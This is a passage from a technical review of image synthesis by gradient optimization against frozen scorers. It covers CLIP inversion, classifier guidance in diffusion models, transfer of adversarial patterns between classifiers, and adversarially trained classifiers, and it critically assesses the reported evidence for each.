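where P_r is a colour picture r pixels wide and r high, r runs from 1 to 224, and "resize" enlarges each picture to full size. The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the pixel values always stay between 0 and 1. The procedure is short:

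1. Add up the enlarged components and apply the formula. To leave room for shifting, make the picture 336 pixels wide instead of 224.
2. Take 32 crops, each 224 pixels wide and shifted by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. Score every crop against the text with three CLIP models and average the gradients.
4. Update all the components at once by plain gradient ascent with a step size of 0.2. After 100 steps, keep the middle 224 pixels of the picture.

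This takes seconds on a single graphics processor. The three CLIP models help only slightly, and one is enough.

The formula can produce any image that pixels can represent, except those with completely black or white values. With all 224 resolutions, the optimizer has about 11.3 million numbers to adjust, 75 times the number of pixel values. The optimizer could leave the coarse components at zero and draw an adversarial pattern in the finest one. Like the scaled Fourier components in feature visualization, the sum is a form of preconditioning, so it changes only the path of the search.

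Each value in P_r controls a block of about (224/r)² pixels and collects the gradient from all of them. A component r pixels wide can hold waves with up to about r/2 cycles across the picture. In a rough calculation that adds up all the components able to hold a given wave, a wave with 2 cycles grows about 14,000 times faster than it would with plain pixels, and one with 100 cycles about 28 times faster. If both have the same gradient, the coarse wave grows about 500 times faster than the fine one, so broad shapes can form within the first few steps, long before fine speckle becomes strong.

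Fort and Whitaker's ablation compares three pictures. Optimizing plain pixels gave an adversarial pattern, and adding augmentations and several CLIP models gave some structure but no coherence. Only the full method gave a natural-looking picture. They write that the augmentations and the sum of resolutions need each other, but the ablation doesn't include a picture made with all the resolutions and no augmentations. Adding one would be easy and would show how much preconditioning achieves alone.

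Fort and Whitaker also measured the power at different spatial frequencies in their pictures. It falls off roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, as it does in natural images. They take this as evidence that the method guides the search towards natural images.

The spectrum is weaker evidence than it looks. In the calculation above, a wave's growth rate falls off roughly as 1/f, so its power falls off as 1/f² even if the gradient is equally strong at all frequencies. Random gradients, which contain no information about natural images, would therefore give about the same spectrum. They would also produce the related pattern that Fort and Lakshminarayanan report, in which the values in each component shrink in proportion to 1/r. The experiments with MACO, which fixes every wave at its natural strength, had already shown that an image can have a natural spectrum and still look unnatural.

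The pictures themselves are better evidence. A person can see a volcano or a sailing boat in them, and the formula has no information about what either looks like, so CLIP must have supplied it. Fort and Whitaker also recovered the main content and style of a photograph from its CLIP vector, which has only 512 numbers.

But the evidence for the method is mostly pictures that Fort and Whitaker chose to show. They didn't report FID, human ratings or a success rate over a large set of texts, and they note that quality varies between runs and prompts. They also found that some CLIP models worked particularly badly, for no obvious reason. If preconditioning and augmentations were sufficient, any accurate CLIP model should work, so the method's success must also depend on some property of the scorer that nobody has identified. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a full theory of why the method avoids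 adversarial patterns.

In *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026) also generate pictures from a frozen CLIP model without a pretrained generator. They represent the image as a small neural network that computes colours from coordinates, with coarse and fine frequencies assigned to different layers. They add an adversarially robust starting point and a loss that ties the result to the statistics of natural images, which suggests that coarse-to-fine optimization wasn't enough on its own.

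Another approach is to train a network to turn CLIP vectors back into images. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022) trains a diffusion model to do this while CLIP stays frozen. A separate model first turns the text's vector into a plausible image vector. The diffusion model learns from real images what usually goes with a given vector. It isn't trained to maximize the CLIP score, so it avoids the search that finds adversarial patterns, but it requires the generative training that Fort and Whitaker wanted to do without.

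### Words in the picture

CLIP-optimized pictures often contain writing. If the prompt asks for a volcano, the search may spell out part of the prompt instead of drawing one, because CLIP gives a high score to an image of the word. Earlier research found units in CLIP that each respond to a photograph of a thing, a drawing of it and its written name.

Fort and Whitaker suppress the writing with a second text that has a negative weight. The objective becomes

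Σᵢ wᵢ cos(v, uᵢ)

where v is the image's vector, the uᵢ are the vectors of several texts, and the wᵢ are their weights. The prompt gets a positive weight, and "Optical Character Recognition" gets −0.3 or −0.6. For many pictures they also used −0.3 for "multiple exposure", to prevent overlapping images, and a positive weight for a list of computer-graphics terms that improves the lighting. Some of the polish in the published pictures therefore comes from texts that a person chose by looking at earlier results.

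Written words in an image are a different kind of failure from noise. Augmentations remove patterns that depend on exact pixels, but a large printed word is still readable after a shift, a crop or some added noise. Requiring a natural spectrum doesn't exclude words either, since photographs often contain signs and labels. Whether a word counts as an adversarial pattern depends on what the score is for. A poster with the word "volcano" on it is a reasonable result if the aim is to find images related to a volcano, but if the aim is a picture of one, the search has exploited the scorer, although in a way anyone can see. The muscular arms on DeepDream's dumbbells were a similar case.

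### What pictures made from CLIP reveal about CLIP

*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues, 2024) used optimized images to study what CLIP had learned. The optimization started from noise at 64 × 64 pixels and ran for 3,400 steps, with the resolution increasing to 128 × 128 after 900 steps and to 224 × 224 after 1,800. Each step averaged over copies of the image with random distortions, colour changes and noise, and the objective penalized total variation and large pixel values.

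CLIP could combine ideas that rarely occur together, such as a panda working as a mad scientist, but it was worse at relations between them. The prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a picture of a big kitten chasing a small dog. This agrees with other evidence that shuffling the words of a caption barely changes its CLIP score. If the score doesn't distinguish which animal is chasing the other, optimizing an image against it can't either, and adding an image prior won't fix this.

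Images optimized against CLIP models trained on 12 or 15 million image-text pairs were much poorer than those optimized against OpenAI's model, which was trained on 400 million. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in content, and the comparison consists of a few examples.

Their most troubling result was sexual imagery from harmless prompts, including "A beautiful landscape". They made 100 pictures for each of nine celebrities' names and ran them through Stable Diffusion's safety checker. With OpenAI's CLIP, the checker flagged between 60 and 94 pictures for four of the five women, and between 7 and 22 for the four men. With a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, a public dataset, it flagged between 7 and 43 for those same four women. The differences between models suggest that the training data is a cause.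 But the checker is an imperfect measure because it also compares CLIP vectors and may respond to some of the same hidden patterns as the target.

The team also looked for gender bias, using a second CLIP model to classify the people in the pictures. It labelled 98 of 100 pictures as men for the prompt "A successful student in university", 97 as men for a mechanic, and all 100 as women for a nurse in a pediatric ward. When the prompt specified a gender, the pictures nearly always matched it.

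These numbers show the direction of a bias much better than its size. Suppose that CLIP scores a typical picture of a male student at 0.301 and the same picture with a woman at 0.300. A search that always moves towards the higher score could produce a man nearly every time, even though the scores differ by only 0.001. The second CLIP model may have similar biases, and could label an unclear figure as a man because the picture shows a student. Kazemi and colleagues caution that behaviour found by generating images from CLIP may not appear in its ordinary uses.

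### Pictures from inside a vision-language model

The same method works on a model's internal layers. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) applies Direct Ascent Synthesis to Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model that also accepts images. It examines how early in the network the word "Jupiter" and a picture of Jupiter have similar representations.

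For each word, they recorded the activations at a chosen layer and subtracted the average over 100 other words to get a vector for what is distinctive about it. They then optimized an image for 600 steps so that its activations at that layer pointed in the same direction as the vector. To encourage a single object, the score gave more weight to parts of the image that already matched the word and, at first, to parts near the centre.

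OpenAI's GPT-5, the held-out judge, had to name what each image showed in one word, usually with the category as a hint ("What animal is in the image if you had to guess?"). In images from the first of the model's 34 layers, GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70% of the seasons. There are four seasons, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, it recognized only animals reliably. It failed to recognize famous people and nationalities at almost every layer.

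Recognition dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20. A possible reason comes from a separate test, in which Wybitul and colleagues compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with photographs of each fruit and with white noise. In roughly the same middle layers, both words were closer to the noise than to the photographs. If a scorer rates noise above photographs before any optimization, maximizing its score is unlikely to produce a picture of fruit. InternVL 3, another vision-language model, did not show this anomaly, and its pictures of animals remained recognizable in the middle layers.

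Writing also appeared here, from the first layer on. Some images described the concept in words instead of depicting it, though the team didn't count how many. GPT-5 can read, so its success rate includes both kinds of image. Both are evidence that text and images share information at a given layer, which is what the team wanted to know, but only the pictures show that the layer represents what a thing looks like.

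GPT-5 also recognized many images that, according to Wybitul and colleagues, people would not easily recognize. GPT-5 had no part in the optimization and comes from a different company than Gemma, so it is about as independent as a model judge can be. Its agreement makes it unlikely that the patterns are peculiar to Gemma, but only people can check whether the patterns are readable to humans.

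## Is classifier guidance in diffusion models an adversarial attack?

Like an adversarial attack, classifier guidance computes the gradient of a frozen classifier's log-probability with respect to the image, then moves the image along that gradient. But in guidance, a diffusion model also denoises the image at every step, which pulls it back towards what photographs look like. Tests with other classifiers suggest that guidance adds both real features of the wanted class and patterns that only the guiding classifier responds to.

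### One guided denoising step

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, derive the method for a diffusion model trained without class labels. To go from a noisy image x_{t+1} to a slightly cleaner one x_t, the model draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. We want to draw x_t given the class y as well. Bayes' rule gives

p(x_t | x_{t+1}, y) = p(x_t | x_{t+1}) · p(y | x_t, x_{t+1}) / p(y | x_{t+1})

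The noisier image is just x_t with random noise added, so once we have x_t, it adds no information about the class. The denominator doesn't depend on x_t and acts as a constant. This leaves

p(x_t | x_{t+1}, y) = Z · p(x_t | x_{t+1}) · p(y | x_t)

where Z is the constant. The diffusion model supplies the first probability and the classifier supplies the second.

Sampling from this product directly is too hard, so the method replaces the classifier's log-probability with a straight line around μ (a first-order Taylor expansion):

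log p(y | x_t) ≈ log p(y | μ) + (x_t − μ) · g

Here g is the gradient of log p(y | x_t) at x_t = μ. Adding the line to the logarithm of the normal distribution and completing the square gives

−½(x_t − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x_t − μ) + (x_t − μ) · g
= −½(x_t − μ − Σg)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x_t − μ − Σg) + ½gᵀΣg

The last term doesn't depend on x_t, so a guided step samples from the same normal distribution as an ordinary denoising step, but with the mean moved from μ to μ + Σg. In practice the program also multiplies the shift by a guidance scale s, which makes the mean μ + sΣg.

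Suppose that for one pixel value μ is 0.30, the variance is 0.01 and the gradient is 2. At scale 1 the mean moves to 0.32, a fifth of a standard deviation. At scale 10 it moves to 0.50, or two standard deviations. Dhariwal and Nichol justify the straight-line approximation on the grounds that each step is very small if there are enough of them. A high scale weakens this justification because it moves the image further from the point where the gradient was calculated.

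### What the guidance scale does

Multiplying the gradient by s is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power s:

s · ∇log p(y | x) = ∇log p(y | x)^s

Guidance at scale s is therefore meant to sample images in proportion to p(x) · p(y | x)^s. Suppose two images are equally likely under the diffusion model, and the classifier assigns the wanted class a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The first should turn up 1.8 times as often at scale 1, and 1.8¹⁰ or about 357 times as often at scale 10. A high scale concentrates the samples on images the classifier is most confident about, which should make them more typical of the class but less varied.

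This distribution has the same form as the one Zhou and colleagues used for feature visualization, with the log-probability as the score. But the guided steps don't sample from it exactly. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) point out in *NatADiff* that the guided distributions at different noise levels don't fit together as stages of one noising process. Guidance still often improves the pictures.

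### Why the classifier trains on noisy images

The derivation needs p(y | x_t), the probability of the class given a noisy image. Early in sampling, x_t is nearly pure noise, and an ordinary classifier isn't trained on images like that. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore trained an ImageNet classifier on images with the same kinds of noise that the diffusion model uses, and gave it the noise level as an extra input.

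Several guidance papers call a classifier trained on noisy images "robust", which readers may confuse with adversarial training, where the perturbations are chosen to fool the network rather than drawn at random. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training with random noise gave hardly any protection against the sign attack, although diffusion training uses much stronger noise.

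Noise may also improve the gradients. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, prove that if a loss's absolute value never exceeds C, its average over random noise of standard deviation σ can't change faster than about 0.8C/σ per unit of distance. Averaging smooths out fine ripples in the loss, like the ones Srinivas and Fleuret constructed. The limit on the slope rises from 0.8C at σ = 1 to 80C at σ = 0.01, so the guarantee becomes very weak as sampling nears the finished image. The theorem also applies to an exact average, which a trained classifier only approximates.

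Shen and colleagues then tested the gradients without a diffusion model, taking 1,000 gradient steps from random backgrounds towards "cock" and "goldfinch". The noise-trained classifier produced something that resembled the target, but an ordinary ResNet-50 did not. When they averaged the ResNet's gradient over ten random augmentations, the target's colour and shape began to appear.

This suggests that noise training has some of the same effects as augmentations in feature visualization, though the comparison includes pictures for only two classes. The noise-trained classifier also received a noise level that decreased during the run, which may have encouraged broad shapes to form first.

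### More pressure, better pictures

Dhariwal and Nichol first tried a guidance scale of 1, the value the derivation calls for. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, which is very high with 1,000 classes, but the images didn't look like that class. When they raised the scale, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images did match. For the Pembroke Welsh corgi, their example, there were few convincing dogs at scale 1 and many at scale 10.

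They measured the effect on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels for an unconditional diffusion model, which is trained without labels, and a conditional one, which already receives the class as an input.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | None | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Unconditional | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
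| Unconditional | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Conditional | None | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Conditional | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the unconditional model, scale 10 was the best setting, and scale 1 was worse than no guidance, so more optimization pressure does not always make images worse. The images at scale 1 scored highly but looked unconvincing because they contained adversarial patterns. Stronger guidance replaced those patterns with recognizable animals.

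For the conditional model, FID improved at scale 1 but got worse at scale 10. Precision and the Inception Score kept rising, while recall fell from 0.63 to 0.32. So strong guidance seems mainly to reduce variety here, and a person looking at single images might not notice any decline.

The table also contains a check on the classifier. If the classifier and the diffusion models were exact, guiding the unconditional model at scale 1 would give the same distribution of images as the conditional model without guidance, because p(x) · p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y). The FID was 33.03 for the guided unconditional model and 10.94 for the conditional one. Errors in the diffusion models and the straight-line approximation may account for part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the classifier's gradients were a poor match for the true ones.

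One plausible explanation of the improvement is that these gradients pointed partly in the right direction but were too weak. A larger scale amplifies both the useful part and the errors, but the diffusion model can remove some of the errors in later steps if they don't look like anything in a photograph. A search on raw pixels has no diffusion model to remove them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly on these models.

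Increasing the guidance scale improves images only up to a point. *What does guidance do?* (2024) tested the same unconditional model and classifier at a range of scales, using a sampler with only 25 steps. With little guidance, too few images showed the right class. Judged by eye, scale 5 seemed to give the best images, and larger scales introduced visual oddities. The best scale probably depends on the sampler.

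### The charge against guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol wrote that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, were less sure, noting that guided sampling can be read as an attempt to confuse a classifier with a gradient-based attack. FID and the Inception Score also rely on a classifier, so guidance might improve these scores simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers.

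The worry is reasonable because adversarial patterns often carry over between networks trained on the same data, and the guiding classifier and the Inception network were both trained on ImageNet. If guidance added a faint texture that both networks associate with corgis, the Inception Score could improve without the pictures looking any different to a person.

Ho and Salimans responded by removing the classifier. We can write classifier guidance as a correction to ε, the noise that the diffusion model predicts in a noisy image z:

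ε̃ = ε(z, c) − wσ∇log p(c | z)

where c is the class, σ is the noise level and w is the strength of guidance. Classifier-free guidance gets a similar correction from the diffusion model alone:

1. Train one diffusion network on labelled images, but replace the label with a blank in a randomly chosen share of the examples. The network learns to predict noise both with and without a label.
2. At each sampling step, run the network twice, once with the wanted label and once with the blank.
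3. Combine the two predictions as ε̃ = (1 + w)ε(z, c) − wε(z), and use the result for the denoising step.

With w = 0 this is ordinary conditional sampling. A larger w amplifies the label's effect on the prediction. The idea comes from Bayes' rule, since p(c | z) is proportional to p(z | c)/p(z). If the two noise predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of log p(c | z), the log-probability of an implicit classifier. But the outputs of a trained network generally aren't the gradient of any function, so in practice there is no classifier for the procedure to attack.

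Ho and Salimans got a trade-off between FID and Inception Score similar to that of classifier guidance, which shows that a method can improve its scores on both metrics without using classifier gradients. Classifier guidance could still be raising its scores adversarially, because two methods can reach similar numbers in different ways. Finding out requires testing the classifier-guided images themselves.

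Strange-looking output at high guidance doesn't have to be adversarial either. In a toy example with three classes, Ho and Salimans show that stronger guidance pushes each class's samples away from the other classes. The same effect appears in one dimension. Suppose two classes follow normal distributions centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier is perfect. The most likely sample for the second class is at 1 without guidance and at about 1.68 with w = 10. Guidance has made the samples more extreme than a typical member of the class, even though the classifier has made no mistake.

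### Scoring guided images with other classifiers

Dinh, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Compress Guidance in Conditional Diffusion Sampling*, tested guided images on classifiers that had not guided them. They used Dhariwal and Nichol's unconditional diffusion model and noise-trained classifier to generate 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet images in 250 steps. One held-out classifier was a copy of the guiding classifier trained for another 10,000 steps, which changed its weights but left its design and accuracy nearly the same. The other was ResNet-152, a standard classifier. The table shows the percentage of images that each classifier assigned to the intended class.

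| Images | Guiding classifier | Retrained copy | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided at all 250 steps | 90.8 | 62.5 | 34.2 |
| Guided at the first 50 steps only | 63.1 | 55.2 | 33.6 |
| Compress Guidance | 91.2 | 64.2 | 34.9 |
| Real photographs | 64.5 | 63.5 | – |

The guiding classifier and its copy are about equally accurate on real photographs, but their accuracy differs by 28 points on guided images. Dinh and colleagues call this "model-fitting", by analogy with overfitting. Guidance fits the image to one classifier's weights, much as training can fit a network too closely to its examples.

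But the copy's 62.5% is almost the same as its accuracy on real photographs. By that measure, the guided images show their class about as clearly as photographs do, and the adversarial part is the amount by which the guiding classifier's score exceeds the copy's. The low figure for ResNet-152 is harder to interpret because Dinh and colleagues don't give its accuracy on real photographs this small. The copy also started from the guiding classifier's weights, so it may share many of its weaknesses. An independently trained classifier with the same architecture might have scored lower.

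The guiding classifier's loss was already close to zero after about 120 of the 250 steps, when the image was still very noisy. The copy's loss stayed high until near the end, when the diffusion model had finished most of the picture.

Comparing the first two rows shows that the last 200 steps of guidance raised the guiding classifier's accuracy by 28 points, the copy's by 7 and ResNet-152's by less than 1. If both runs used the same guidance scale, most of what late guidance adds is specific to the guiding classifier. This fits the smoothness result of Shen and colleagues, which guarantees little once the noise is low. Dinh and colleagues still count stopping guidance early as a failure, because the images lost some features of their class.

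The paper's own method, Compress Guidance, computes the gradient at only 50 of the 250 steps and enlarges the shifts at those steps to make up for the ones it skips. FID improved from 6.40 to 5.91. The gap between the guiding classifier and its copy shrank only from 28.3 to 27.0 points, so most of the model-fitting remained. Ordinary guidance towards "goldfish" often exaggerated the colour orange and neglected other details, and Compress Guidance did this less.

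Classifier-free guidance may have a related weakness. Dinh and colleagues applied it at 8 of Stable Diffusion's 50 steps instead of all of them, and FID improved from 16.04 to 14.04. They suspect a form of model-fitting. But too much guidance of any kind reduces variety, which could worsen FID even without model-fitting.

### Classifiers that never saw noise

Training a special classifier for every diffusion model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers have tried to guide the models with ordinary ones. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) studied why this fails. They made a simple dataset, SportBalls, in which each image shows one of four kinds of ball on a white background. A classifier trained on clean images got 99.2% of clean test images right but only 26.65% of noisy ones, barely better than guessing. One trained on noisy images got 64.1% of the noisy ones right.

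They also measured the angle between the guidance directions at successive steps. The directions stayed fairly consistent for the noise-trained classifier but were almost perpendicular for the ordinary one, as random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually are. The ordinary classifier therefore pushed the image a different way at every step, and the pushes mostly cancelled.

One remedy is to let the diffusion model clean up the image before the classifier scores it. From the predicted noise, the program can estimate the finished image in a single calculation:

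x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

where ᾱ_t is the share of the original image's variance that remains at step t. The classifier scores x̂₀, and the program backpropagates through both the classifier and the diffusion model to get a gradient for x_t. This takes much more memory than ordinary guidance.

With plain guidance from the ordinary classifier, 10 of 64 images ended up in the target class. Scoring the denoised estimate raised this to 25. Smoothing the gradients with Adam made no difference by itself, but combined with the denoised estimate it raised the count to 55, and FID fell from 126.5 to 24.3. Steadier gradients apparently help only when the gradients are already meaningful. FID is very unreliable with only 64 images, so these numbers are best treated as pilot results.

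Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, with about 50,000 images per setting on SportBalls and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Plain guidance from an ordinary classifier produced no usable samples because it pushed the images so far from anything the diffusion model could process that denoising never recovered them.

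Their best method combines the denoised estimate with a running average of the gradients:

ν_t = 0.99 · ν_{t−1} + 0.01 · g_t

ν_{t−1} is the average from the previous sampling step and g_t is the new gradient. A direction that persists over many steps builds up to full strength in this average. If the gradients were independent and random, the average would settle at about 7% of the size of a single one. This is similar to averaging over augmentations, but uses successive versions of the image instead. The average also starts at zero and reaches only 63% of a constant gradient after 100 steps, so the classifier has little influence while the image is noisiest and the classifier's gradients are least reliable.

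For the CelebA attribute "female", the method reached a class FID of 13.9. Class FID compares the guided images with real images of the target class only. That was better than the best result with the noise-trained classifier. On SportBalls, now with three kinds of ball, the target was a baseball:

| SportBalls images | Accuracy for "baseball" (%) | Class FID | Overall FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 29.63 | 155.19 | 54.37 |
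| Ordinary classifier with both remedies | 91.05 | 18.52 | 69.64 |

Overall FID rises because it compares the images with the whole dataset, and a set of only baseballs will differ from a mixture of three kinds, so the rise isn't a sign of damage.

The accuracy is less reliable because Vaeth and colleagues computed it with the guiding classifier. Dinh and colleagues' experiment shows how misleading this can be. The class FID is better evidence because it uses a different network. It fell from 155 to 18.5, which would be hard to achieve without generating images of baseballs.

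The result on CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face images, is less convincing. The guiding classifier labelled more than 99% of the images "female", but class FID improved by only 7.5 points, and the pictures show male faces altered slightly towards what the classifier labels female. Most faces in the dataset are already female, so class FID had less room to improve. Even so, we would expect small changes and near-perfect accuracy if adversarial patterns contributed to the score.

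Other papers disagree about whether noise training matters. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) reports that ordinary classifiers, suitably adjusted, can beat both noise-trained classifiers and classifier-free guidance on ImageNet. It also reports that noise-trained classifiers gave less accurate probabilities than ordinary ones at high noise levels. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026), however, still describes the gradients of ordinary classifiers as often weak or misaligned, especially at high noise levels. The disagreement may result from differences in how carefully each team adjusts the classifier.

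Overconfidence is one of the problems that such adjustments address. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability is

∇log p = (1 − p) · ∇(z_wanted − z_other)

where p is the probability of the wanted class and the z's are logits. At p = 0.5 the classifier pushes with half of its full strength, and at p = 0.99 with a hundredth. If a classifier becomes certain too early, guidance practically stops while the picture is still unformed. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes this happening with ordinary classifiers, after which the remaining steps amount to unguided generation. A third approach is to train the guiding classifier adversarially, as Kawar and colleagues proposed and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still does.

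### Natural-looking pictures of the wrong thing

When guidance by an ordinary classifier fails, it usually doesn't produce noise. Shen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on clean images to steer a diffusion model towards "indigo bird". The classifier's loss ended up low both in a run that worked and in one that failed, so a low loss didn't show that the guidance had worked.

In the explanation Collins and colleagues suggest, the diffusion model keeps the sample close to natural images, while the classifier pulls it towards the nearest region with the target label. For an ordinary classifier, that region is often a pocket of adversarial examples right beside the natural images. The sample can meet both constraints by staying a realistic picture of something else, with a change too small to see. Similarly, FuseDream's first attempt to generate a cat raised the CLIP score but left BigGAN's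 dog in place.

Some researchers cause this failure on purpose by asking the diffusion model for one class, such as a burger, and guiding it with a classifier's gradient for another, such as a banana. Collins and colleagues compared this approach with their own method, NatADiff, using Stable Diffusion as the generator and ResNet-50 as the guiding classifier. The table shows the percentage of images that classifiers got wrong. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the standard bounded attack.

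| Images | ResNet-50 | Eight other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3 | 2.9–10.9 |
| Photographs altered with PGD | 99.4 | 4.4–11.8 |
| Guidance towards a random wrong class | 99.6 | 25.8–35.0 |
| NatADiff with a random wrong class | 96.9 | 36.8–60.1 |

The PGD images fool almost no classifiers except their target. Guided images seem to transfer better, but the unaltered photographs are the wrong baseline for them because Stable Diffusion sometimes draws an unclear or incorrect object even without guidance. Classifiers would get some of those images wrong too. The comparison doesn't show how many, so we can't tell from the figures of 26% to 35% how much of the error came from guidance.

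NatADiff tries to generate images that cause the kinds of mistakes classifiers make on real photographs. These mistakes often come from context. For example, a network that has learned to associate sharks with open water may mislabel a shark lying on sand. The method averages the classifier's output over augmented copies of the denoised estimate to weaken invisible patterns. It also steers the diffusion model partly towards a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one, so that features of the wrong class appear in the picture. When the wrong class was similar to the true one rather than random, the images fooled other classifiers 45% to 72% of the time, depending on the network.

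The augmentations weren't enough without the second prompt. Collins and colleagues think the augmentations removed the adversarial pockets next to natural images but not those further away, so the classifier's gradient could still push the sample off course. Shen and colleagues, who used augmentations to improve guidance, also concluded that adversarial gradients can't be eliminated completely without training.

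Some of the successes behind NatADiff's high transfer rates aren't classifier errors in the usual sense. The test treats the class the researchers asked for as correct, but they use the second prompt to add features of another class. If a picture contains parts of both a burger and a banana, a classifier that labels it "banana" may be responding to the banana parts.

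## Does an adversarially trained classifier solve the problem?

Adversarial training removes most of the noise by changing the classifier instead of the optimization method. If a classifier has been trained on attacked images, plain gradient ascent on the pixels usually produces something a person can recognize, even without augmentations or penalties. But the pictures are often incoherent, the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs, and nothing guarantees how it will behave when an image changes as much as image synthesis requires.

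### Training on the worst nearby image

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training images. Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst image within a fixed distance of it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss for the correct label y, and E is the average over the training images. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains it to withstand the attack.

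Finding the exact worst image is too hard, so the program approximates it with projected gradient descent. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used an L2 limit of 3 for ImageNet, which is about 2 brightness levels out of 255 if the change is spread evenly. With their settings, one round of training goes like this:

1. Take a labelled photograph x and start with δ at zero or at a small random value.
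2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the pixels, rescale it to length 0.5, and add it to δ. This makes the classifier more wrong about the image.
3. If δ is now longer than 3, shrink it back to 3. A change of length 3.3, for example, gets multiplied by 3/3.3, or about 0.91.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times in all.
5. Keep δ fixed, treat x + δ as an ordinary training image with the correct label y, and update the weights.

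It isn't obvious that step 5 lowers the worst-case loss, because the worst image changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justify the step with Danskin's theorem. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, the weight gradient at that image also gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, but the researchers saw the loss fall steadily in their experiments.

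We can calculate the effect exactly for a linear scorer. Suppose its score, w · x, should be positive for one class and negative for the other. Changing each input by at most ε can move the score towards the wrong class by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), the same sum that made the sign attack so powerful. Adversarial training therefore penalizes every weight, and an input keeps its weight only if it helps by more than the penalty. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, saw this in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels that correlated only weakly with the label, which ordinary training had given some weight.

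### Perceptually aligned gradients

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the input gradients of deep networks. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that a person would consider relevant. The team did no processing other than rescaling and clipping the values for display.

The difference between adversarially trained and ordinary networks was clearer when Tsipras and colleagues followed the gradient a long way. They adversarially trained a network on a reduced version of ImageNet with an L2 limit of 1, then raised its loss on a photograph while allowing changes of up to 40. The result often looked like a picture of another class. Researchers now call this property perceptually aligned gradients. The same procedure on an ordinary network gave a noisy version of the original photograph. Tsipras and colleagues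 described their experiments as exploratory. They presented pictures as evidence and did not measure alignment.

Santurkar and colleagues turned the effect into a way of generating images. They start from a blurry random image x₀, drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of the wanted class y, and solve

x = argmin L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x₀‖₂ ≤ 40

by projected gradient descent, with 60 steps of size 1. The search has no augmentations, no generator and no penalty on fine detail. The starting image does contain the typical colours and coarse layout of the class, so it acts as a weak image prior.

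The team showed randomly selected results, which makes the pictures better evidence than a hand-picked set. They also reported Inception Scores and compared them with those of BigGAN, then the leading GAN:

| Images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet the classifier's Inception Score of 259.0 beat BigGAN's, but its FID was far worse, at 36.0 compared with 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that their images are "essentially adversarial examples", which often transfer between networks, so the Inception network probably classifies them with high confidence, and this raises the score. The images were also slightly smaller than BigGAN's, which affects the score. The comparison had no human ratings, so the higher Inception Score doesn't show that the classifier's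 pictures were better, and the FID suggests that they were a good deal worse.

The method works even though this classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50, which has the same architecture. So accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to how well a scorer will work as a target for optimization.

### Why the gradients improve

Both of Srinivas and Fleuret's constructions for changing a classifier's gradients can still work under adversarial training. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the loss unchanged on attacked images too, and adding a fine ripple changes the loss at the worst nearby image by no more than the ripple's height. Changing the gradients arbitrarily therefore doesn't always change the training loss. Kawar and colleagues suggest that it must, because the attack follows the gradients, and *Correcting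 Flows with Marginal Matching* repeats this reasoning.

Adversarial training limits how much the loss can rise anywhere within the radius. This makes it hard to raise the score much with the invisible changes that an unconstrained search normally uses, so the search has to make larger ones. But a large change could still be meaningless, so we need another reason why it looks like the target class.

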